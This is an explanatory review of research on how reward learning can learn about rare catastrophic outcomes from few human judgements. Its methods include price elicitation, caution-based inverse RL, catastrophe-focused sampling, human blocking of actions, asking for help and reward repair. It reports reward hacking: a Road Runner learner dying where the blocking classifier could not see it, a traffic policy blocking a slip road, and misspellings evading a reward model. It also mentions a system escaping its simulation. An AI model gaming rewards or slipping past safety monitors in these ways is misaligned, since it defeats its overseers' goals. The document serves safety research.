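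Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete set of preferences between gambles over episodes determines the reward function except for its overall scale, potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards for steps that can never occur. None of these affects which policy is best in that environment.

The method is demanding for labellers. Someone who treats 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as equally negligible can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten, and someone who refuses the gamble at any risk gives only a lower limit. Whitfill and Slocum tested asking people for a price, and suggest lottery choices as future work.

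Labellers stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. This took about 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. In one experiment, each labeller judged two versions of a chatbot that differed on three prompts. In 90% of cases, training on prices favoured the version that the labeller preferred overall, compared with 83% for training on choices.

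Prices would also help with the weight problem. If a reward model is trained to predict prices with squared error, missing a gap of 1,001 in 10 of 10,000 comparisons raises its average squared error by about 1,000, so those 10 comparisons strongly affect training. But because squaring magnifies large errors, a few careless labels could also distort the whole model.

The evidence for prices does not extend to catastrophes. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of a high price, the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message. The labellers also stated amounts without paying them. And people can find it harder to give numbers than to make choices. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that direct comparisons can contain fewer mistakes than comparisons derived from people's scores.

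### Caution as evidence of size

People also show how bad an outcome would be by how much trouble they take to avoid it. A robot's operator may slow down near a person, even if no accident has ever happened. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, use this kind of caution in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Avoidance alone does not show whether the expert is avoiding a nuisance or a disaster.

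Their test was a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of it. For each move, the player chooses a direction and a level of care $c$. The move goes as intended with probability $1-2^{-c}$ and otherwise slips in a random direction. Each extra level of care halves the chance of a slip but adds a fixed penalty.

A simplified calculation shows why this reveals the size of the loss. Let $k$ be the cost of one more level, $f$ the share of slips that go over the cliff and $L$ the loss from falling. A rational player adds care until the next level costs more than it saves, so choosing level $c$ implies

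$$\frac{2^{c}\,k}{f} \le L \le \frac{2^{c+1}\,k}{f}$$

If each level of care lowers the reward by 1 and a quarter of slips are fatal, a player who chooses level 8 must value the loss from a fatal slip at between 1,024 and 2,048. We can therefore estimate the loss to within a factor of two from a single choice, without anyone falling.

Hanslope and Aitchison's baseline was a standard method that ignores care. From 10,000 episodes, it located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Using levels of care, they recovered the penalty's severity from 100 episodes played by a computer player following the best policy. Ten episodes played by one of the two researchers were also enough, though the estimated rewards varied a lot.

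This is a promising result from a very small test. The baseline used a different algorithm in a world without slips, so care was not the only difference. In the runs with the computer player, the algorithm also selected the reward that favoured the expert's actions by the widest margin, capped at 1,000, and that cap may account for part of the estimated severity. The human player knew the game well and set the level of care by holding down a key. In real work, an observer would have to infer care from something like speed and know what the expert gives up by taking it. Caution also reflects only the dangers the expert knows about, and people can be careful out of habit or fear of blame.

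### How a few labels can cover many outcomes

Reward models can learn about rare outcomes from few labels because they don't have to learn about each outcome separately. Suppose a network represents each answer as a list of features $z$ and computes the reward as a weighted sum, $r = \theta^\top z$. If the ten catastrophic answers all recommend a dangerous dose, and one feature represents this, the ten comparisons all help estimate the same weight. The model will then give a low score to an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug that appears in none of the comparisons. Temporal-difference learning benefits in a similar way when many starting points lead to the same near miss.

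A reward model can generalise from a few labelled catastrophic answers only if the network already has a feature that separates them from ordinary answers, and unseen catastrophes have that feature too. If ten labelled catastrophic answers have nothing in common, each comparison adjusts a different weight, and an eleventh kind of catastrophe gets no penalty. Optimisation makes the second condition harder to meet because it favours harmful answers that lack the feature.

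*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several kinds of reward model, including some that keep the underlying network fixed and train only a small final part. These did much better when the network had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general language model. A few labels therefore seem to be more useful when a lot of related feedback has already shaped the network's features.

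*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) provides evidence that harmlessness can carry over to new prompts. It tested chatbots on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial harmful requests that were not used to train the reward model or the separate model of harm. A language model rated the trained chatbots' answers as less harmful than those of the chatbot before RLHF. The variants that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes mostly did better than a standard method. But these requests probably share features with other harmful requests, so the test doesn't measure how often the chatbots fail on truly unfamiliar ones.

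Direct measurements of reward-model errors on rare cases are harder to find. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) hypothesises that reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, is basically a failure to generalise to rare inputs, and proposes studying the model's internal circuits. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a more practical check, which searches for rewritten answers that keep their meaning but get the wrong score, such as a good answer that scores below a bad one. It also tests whether misspelling harmful words gets them past the reward model.

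### Can a reward model's uncertainty give a warning?

A single Bradley-Terry score has no error bar. Developers can get one by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree, or by keeping a probability distribution over the final weights $\theta$. They can then lower the score of any answer the models are unsure about. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula for the lowered score,

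$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the plausible rewards for one answer. If they follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it simplifies to $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. A large $\beta$ gives nearly the plain mean and a small one gives nearly the worst case.

Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −5. The mean is −0.2, but with $\beta = 1$ the formula gives −3.4, so two low scores are enough to make the answer unattractive. If all ten models miss the same problem and score the answer at 1, the formula also gives 1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the models in an ensemble can fail in the same way, and models trained on the same ten catastrophes are likely to. Their paper is purely theoretical and assumes that the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

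The unknown size of a catastrophe is a hard test of that assumption. In the earlier example with ten straight losses and $\lambda = 0.01$, the estimated gap was 5.2. A standard approximation, which uses the curvature of the log-likelihood, puts its standard deviation at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda + m\,\sigma'(\Delta)}}$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the function $\sigma$. One-sided comparisons have a slope close to zero, so they hardly reduce the uncertainty, and the result is 5.2 ± 4.0. To save computation, the Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and replaces the slope with 1 for every comparison. The estimate then becomes 5.2 ± 0.3, which makes the size of the catastrophe look well established. Neither range comes anywhere near 1,001, because the prior had already ruled that out.

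*RewardUQ* found that no method was best throughout, and it attributed the shrinking gains from larger models to overconfidence. On average, the predicted probabilities were fairly accurate, with a calibration error below 0.1. But calibration error weights all comparisons equally, as accuracy does. If a model were confidently wrong on all ten catastrophic comparisons in a set of 10,000, its calibration error would rise by at most 0.001. *RewardUQ* also didn't test whether its uncertainty estimates remain reliable while a policy trains against the reward model, when the policy may move towards answers that are rare in the data.

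## Choosing which outcomes people should judge

The ten catastrophic comparisons in the last section came from a random sample of 10,000. Judging that many takes about 83 hours at 30 seconds each. If one comparison in 1,000 is catastrophic, a sample of that size still has a 46% chance of containing fewer than ten catastrophes. If the rate is one in a million, finding ten takes about ten million judgements.

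But a developer can usually choose which outcomes the judges see. If half of those outcomes are catastrophic, it takes about 20 judgements to get ten catastrophic examples. Such a sample doesn't show how common catastrophes are, so anyone using it to estimate their frequency has to apply importance weights. It is difficult to find catastrophes to show people, because the developer doesn't know where they are and must not let them happen.

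### Guessing where the catastrophes are

*Online Learning 2*, an Alignment Forum post on bandit learning with catastrophes, calculates how much a good guess helps. The idea is Jessica Taylor's. A learner has to choose one of $K$ policies to deploy. It can first test them on any input, because the trials are simulated or because human overseers only evaluate what the policy would have done. Once deployed, the chosen policy should almost never cause a catastrophe.

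On input $x$, policy $i$ earns a reward $R(x,i)$ between 0 and $b$ and has a catastrophic risk $C(x,i)$. Its payoff is

$$M(x,i) = R(x,i) - \frac{C(x,i)}{\tau}$$

The small number $\tau$ is the risk tolerance, so $1/\tau$ is the price of a catastrophe. Inputs in deployment come from a known distribution $p$, and $c_i$ is the average risk of policy $i$ over those inputs. The risk distribution is the ideal distribution for sampling failures, from the discussion of importance sampling:

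$$q_i(x) = \frac{p(x)\,C(x,i)}{c_i}$$

If a driving policy crashes only on icy bridges, $q_i$ puts all its probability on icy bridges, however rare they are.

The learner doesn't know $q_i$ but has a guess $\hat q_i$. The post assumes that the guess contains a grain of truth, which means that for some known constant $a$,

$$\hat q_i(x) \ge \frac{q_i(x)}{a} \quad \text{for every input and every policy}$$

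With $a = 100$, the guessed probability of dangerous inputs can be up to 100 times too low. A tester who runs 1% of the trials on icy bridges will then see the crash after about 100 trials on average, whether icy bridges make up a thousandth or a billionth of real driving.

The obvious alternative is to draw inputs from $p$ and average the payoffs. Median Elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, then finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of steps proportional to

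$$\frac{K\,(b + 1/\tau)^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The $1/\tau$ appears because a single payoff can be as low as $-1/\tau$. To avoid it, the post draws one input $x$ from $p$ to measure the reward and another input $x'$ from $\hat q_i$ to measure the risk, and it caps the charge for risk:

$$S_i = R(x,i) - \min\left\{a(b+\epsilon),\ \frac{p(x')\,C(x',i)}{\hat q_i(x')\,\tau}\right\}$$

Without the cap, the average charge is the correct penalty, $c_i/\tau$. By the definition of $q_i$, a single charge equals $c_i/\tau$ times $q_i(x')/\hat q_i(x')$, and the grain of truth keeps that ratio below $a$. There are then two cases.

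- If the correct penalty is at most $b+\epsilon$, no charge ever exceeds the cap, so the average of $S_i$ is exactly the policy's true payoff.
- If the correct penalty is higher, the average charge is still at least $b+\epsilon$. The policy then scores $-\epsilon$ or less and loses to a completely safe policy, which scores at least 0. The post assumes that one of the $K$ policies is completely safe.

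The cap therefore can't make a dangerous policy win, and the number of steps is now proportional to

$$\frac{K\,\big(b + a(b+\epsilon)\big)^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The quality of the guess, $a$, has replaced the price of a catastrophe. With $b = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.001$ and $a = 10$, the range of a single payoff drops from 1,001 to 12, which reduces the number of steps about 7,000-fold. If $\tau$ is one in a million instead, the first bound grows about a millionfold and the second doesn't change. (The post gives the speed-up as the ratio of the two ranges, but its bounds imply the square of that.)

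### Objections to the guess

One commenter on *Online Learning 2* suggested that repeatedly drawing inputs from the guess and checking that a policy never fails would be simpler and work about as well. If a policy always fails on its dangerous inputs, each trial has at least a $1/a$ chance of exposing it. By the rule of three, about $3a$ trials without a failure are then enough to rule out such failures, or 30 trials for $a = 10$. The number of trials grows in proportion to $a$, whereas the post's bound grows with $a^2$.

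The reply conceded that the square is almost certainly unnecessary and sketched a way to reduce it. It also pointed out that the methods have different aims, because the post's method trades off a small risk against reward while the simpler one allows no risk. The simpler method is probably good enough when some safe policy also earns a good reward.

The post's own objections seem more serious. It may be very hard to find a guess with a grain of truth for every policy on every input, and the developer may not know $p$. The trial phase also has to be harmless, which it isn't if the system can escape from its simulation.

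A follow-up post, *Online Learning 3*, has the learner choose when to use its exploration steps to check for catastrophes. It proves that both the regret, meaning the reward lost compared with the best policy, and the number of exploration steps can grow more slowly than the total number of steps. The learner still needs a grain of truth, and the total of its initial overestimates of how often it should check can be too high by at most a constant factor.

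### Judging behaviour that never happened

People can also judge invented episodes. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first trained a model of the environment on random behaviour, with no person involved. Their system then used this model to construct short episodes. A user labelled every step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the labels trained a group of four reward networks. The system searched for four kinds of episode:

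- episodes on which the four networks disagree most
- episodes with the highest predicted reward, some of which turn out to be bad behaviour that the networks overrate
- episodes with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe behaviour
- episodes as different as possible from those already labelled

The search can also favour episodes that are probable under the environment model, so that the user can make sense of them.

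In a navigation task, the agent started near the goal during training and near a trap in the final test. Two baselines collected judgments only on places the agent reached in training, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. With invented queries, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered the trap. But Reddy and colleagues set up this task as a sanity check, and the system could query any point on the map. When they evaluated in the training environment instead, the invented queries did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

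A car-racing game gives better evidence about rare outcomes. Leaving out the lowest-reward episodes hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind, because the car seldom reaches unsafe states unless the system looks for them. Each invented episode had 50 steps, so one round of four episodes took 200 labels. At first the search produced incomprehensible episodes, so the researchers had to start each one from a real state to keep it realistic.

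All these experiments replaced the user with a program that knew the true rewards, so the results don't show how well people judge invented episodes. Collecting the random behaviour can also cause real harm, although one environment model can serve many tasks.

### Blocking actions before they take effect

A person can instead watch the real system and stop it in time. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), one of the researchers watched a learner play Atari games for about 4.5 hours and blocked every catastrophic action. Each time, the game received a safe action instead and the learner received a penalty. A classifier trained on the researcher's decisions then took over the blocking permanently.

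The human time this takes is

$$\text{time} = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle went near the bottom of the screen. With 0.8 seconds per observation, one catastrophe in 166 observations and 120 examples, the formula gives 4.4 hours.

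The 120 examples were enough because the rule was simple, and they came quickly because an untrained learner makes the forbidden move often. After the learner had been trained to avoid the move, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from such a learner would take about 110 days. It is therefore quickest to collect examples of catastrophes before the system has learned to avoid them.

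The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version of that classifier had failed after 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of the first level for extra points, and the learner found a way to do this in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier didn't recognise it. Deaths became almost as frequent as they were without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels and retrained the classifier, which reduced the average death rate 20-fold.

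Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them never eliminated catastrophes, apparently because the learner kept forgetting to avoid them. Even after it had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A learner that avoids a catastrophe stops receiving examples of it, so it can forget what it learned.

The results from 2017 and 2019 are now mostly of historical interest because they come from small networks playing simple games. But the cost formula still applies wherever a person reviews actions one at a time.

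### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Most of the time a person spends watching goes on safe actions. It would be cheaper if the system asked only when it needed help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove when this can work. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action as far as the mentor knows. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the chance that action $y$ avoids catastrophe on input $x$ in round $t$, which the learner never observes. With $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy, the regret is the mentor's chance of getting through every round minus the learner's:

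$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The central assumption is local generalization, which says that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation costs little:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Their first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, the learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of rounds in which it asks shrinks to zero. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

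The proof divides the inputs into many sections that contain no information about one another. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, split into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk and the other has an average risk of one in 40,000, which local generalization allows when $L = 1$. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It takes the risky action about 450,000 times, so its chance of getting through every round safely is about 1 in 77,000.

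In their second theorem, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks at random now and then, and reduces the weights of candidates that disagree with the mentor, which keeps mistakes infrequent. It also asks whenever the input is far from every input on which the mentor has taken the proposed action, which limits the harm from each mistake.

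The guarantee is about the very long run. If $n$ numbers describe each input, then over $T$ rounds the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ and the regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a million rounds, that is about 100,000 questions if $n = 1$ and 720,000 if $n = 10$. With $n = 10$, the regret term is still about one half, and real situations usually take more than ten numbers to describe.

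Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether a system can recognise unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks to identify handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.25 for asking for help, then showed the system images of clothes and letters. A network that took the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help on less than 2% of the clothes. Their most cautious method uses 20 networks and chooses actions based on the worst of their predictions. When it worked out a policy for one image at a time, it asked for help on 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. It asked on only 2% of ordinary digits. The letters it didn't ask about tended to look like digits, such as o and s. When it worked out one policy for all the new images, it asked on only 29% of the clothes and 6% of the letters.

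A system with nobody to ask may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies settings in which a single action can do irreparable harm. It proves that some versions of the problem cannot be solved, and gives a cautious algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds for any fixed distribution of inputs.

### Choosing the form of the question

A yes-or-no answer takes less effort than a demonstration but contains less information. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a method that chooses both the situation to ask about and the form of the question. The robot knows its task but not which side effects matter. In one test, it has to reach a goal without breaking vases, and breaking one on a hard floor is worse than on carpet.

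The method first groups situations by their recorded features, such as whether there is a vase or a carpet. In each round it takes at least one situation from every group, and more from groups where earlier feedback contradicted the robot's predictions. It then selects a feedback format, such as approval, correction, ranking or demonstration. The choice depends on how informative the format has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond, with a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used.

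The grouped method finds rare outcomes sooner because it samples from every group. If one situation in 1,000 contains a vase on a hard floor, random sampling takes 1,000 questions on average to reach one, but the grouped method asks about one in the first round. This works only if the features record what makes the situation dangerous. In the navigation and vase tasks, the features allowed only three groups.

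In four simulated tasks, the method caused about as much damage as the best alternative, or less. Avoiding damage made the robot less efficient. In the vase task, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 to 63, compared with 54 for a robot that knew all the penalties in advance. Anand and Saisubramanian simulated most of the feedback and assumed it was always accurate, and they leave user studies to future work.

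### Repairing a hand-written reward

A designer can often write a reward function that is mostly right, in which case people only need to judge the part that is wrong. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) introduce Preference-Based Reward Repair, which adds a learned correction $g$ to the designer's reward.

One of their tests involves self-driving cars joining a motorway. The designer wants short journeys for everyone but rewards a high average speed. The policy that maximises this reward blocks the slip road, so that traffic already on the motorway can go as fast as possible. The repair works in a loop:

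1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask people to compare its episodes with those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre.
3. Update the correction and start again.

Blocking a slip road is presumably rare in ordinary traffic, but a policy trained on the flawed reward does it constantly, so the comparisons include many examples of it. Training has the same effect here as a good guess at the risk distribution. Comparisons can't show exactly how bad the blocking is, but the penalty only has to be large enough to stop it, and the next round tests whether it is.

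A comparison also leaves open which of the two episodes had the wrong reward. Let $e^+$ be the preferred episode and $e^-$ the other one, and let $D^+$ and $D^-$ be the pairs that the designer's reward ranks correctly and incorrectly. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(e^+)^2 + g(e^-)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(e^+)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two terms keep the correction near zero except on episodes that the designer's reward overrated, so most of the change is a penalty for those. Both terms fade as training continues, in case the designer's reward was too low somewhere instead.

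Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small grid world. Within the number of comparisons they allowed, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. After two updates, it already led on three tasks and tied with learning a reward from scratch on the traffic task. It also beat the reference policy on all four tasks.

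The experiments used simulated preferences and only three training runs per method. On the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse. The guarantee that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons.

Reward repair is best at finding errors that a policy exploits. If the policy instead causes a crash by accident in one episode out of 1,000, crashes remain rare in the comparisons, and how bad the crash is then matters too.

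### A catastrophe nobody imagined

Suppose a cleaning robot mixes two products in one job out of 1,000, and the mixture gives off an odourless toxic gas. The designer has never thought of this, and none of the robot's models represent it.

If the guessed risk distribution leaves out mixing, the tests never include it, and the robot passes them all. Defensive sampling would include some mixing by drawing half of the tests from ordinary jobs, but finding ten examples would then take about 20,000 judgements, twice as many as random labelling.

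Invented episodes are no better, because an environment model that has never included the gas can't show it. The search for unusual episodes might find the mixing, but the user would see only a clean floor at the end.

A person who blocks actions can stop the mixing without having foreseen it, but they have to be watching when it is about to happen and recognise it. An event that occurs once in 100,000 observations has about an 18% chance of appearing among the 20,000 that Saunders and colleagues labelled for Pong.

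Asking for help works if mixing the products looks unfamiliar to the robot. It may not, because the robot has handled each product many times, and the combination could mislead it the way a letter o among digits can look like a zero. The local generalization assumption rules out the hardest version of this problem, because it requires the mentor's choice in one situation to be nearly safe in any similar one. Grouping situations by their features fails in a similar way if the features record which product the robot is holding but not what is already on the floor.

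If the mixing speeds up cleaning and the reward is for speed, the trained robot will do it all the time, so reward repair will find it. If the mixing is an accident, reward repair will have few examples to learn from.

### A catastrophe the judge would not recognise

Now suppose people do see the robot mix the products, but they notice only the clean floor and approve. All of these methods then record the mixing as safe, and asking more questions only strengthens that conclusion. With reward repair, a preference for the faster job would push the robot towards mixing. A learner that asks for help would copy a mentor who mixes the products, and its regret would be zero, because regret compares its performance only with the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

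Judges who recognize a danger only some of the time also produce misleading labels. If they spot it one time in five, getting ten correct labels takes 50 examples of mixing, and they label the other 40 safe. A reward model trained on all 50 would learn that mixing is harmful 20% of the time.

Sometimes the judge would recognise the harm but has to assess the action before the harm appears. In Pong, a player can make the decisive mistake hundreds of frames before losing the point. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. An invented episode can help because it can continue until the consequences appear, but the environment model must predict them correctly.

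Reddy and colleagues expect that users may be unable to judge behaviour at all in long, complicated tasks, such as running a public transport system or planning a series of drug treatments. They suggest combining their method with recursive reward modelling or iterated amplification, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. With such help, people could recognise that the mixture is dangerous if the assistant's training covered the relevant chemistry. If nobody knows that the gas forms, people can learn of the danger only from measurements, such as air sensor readings or records of who later falls ill.
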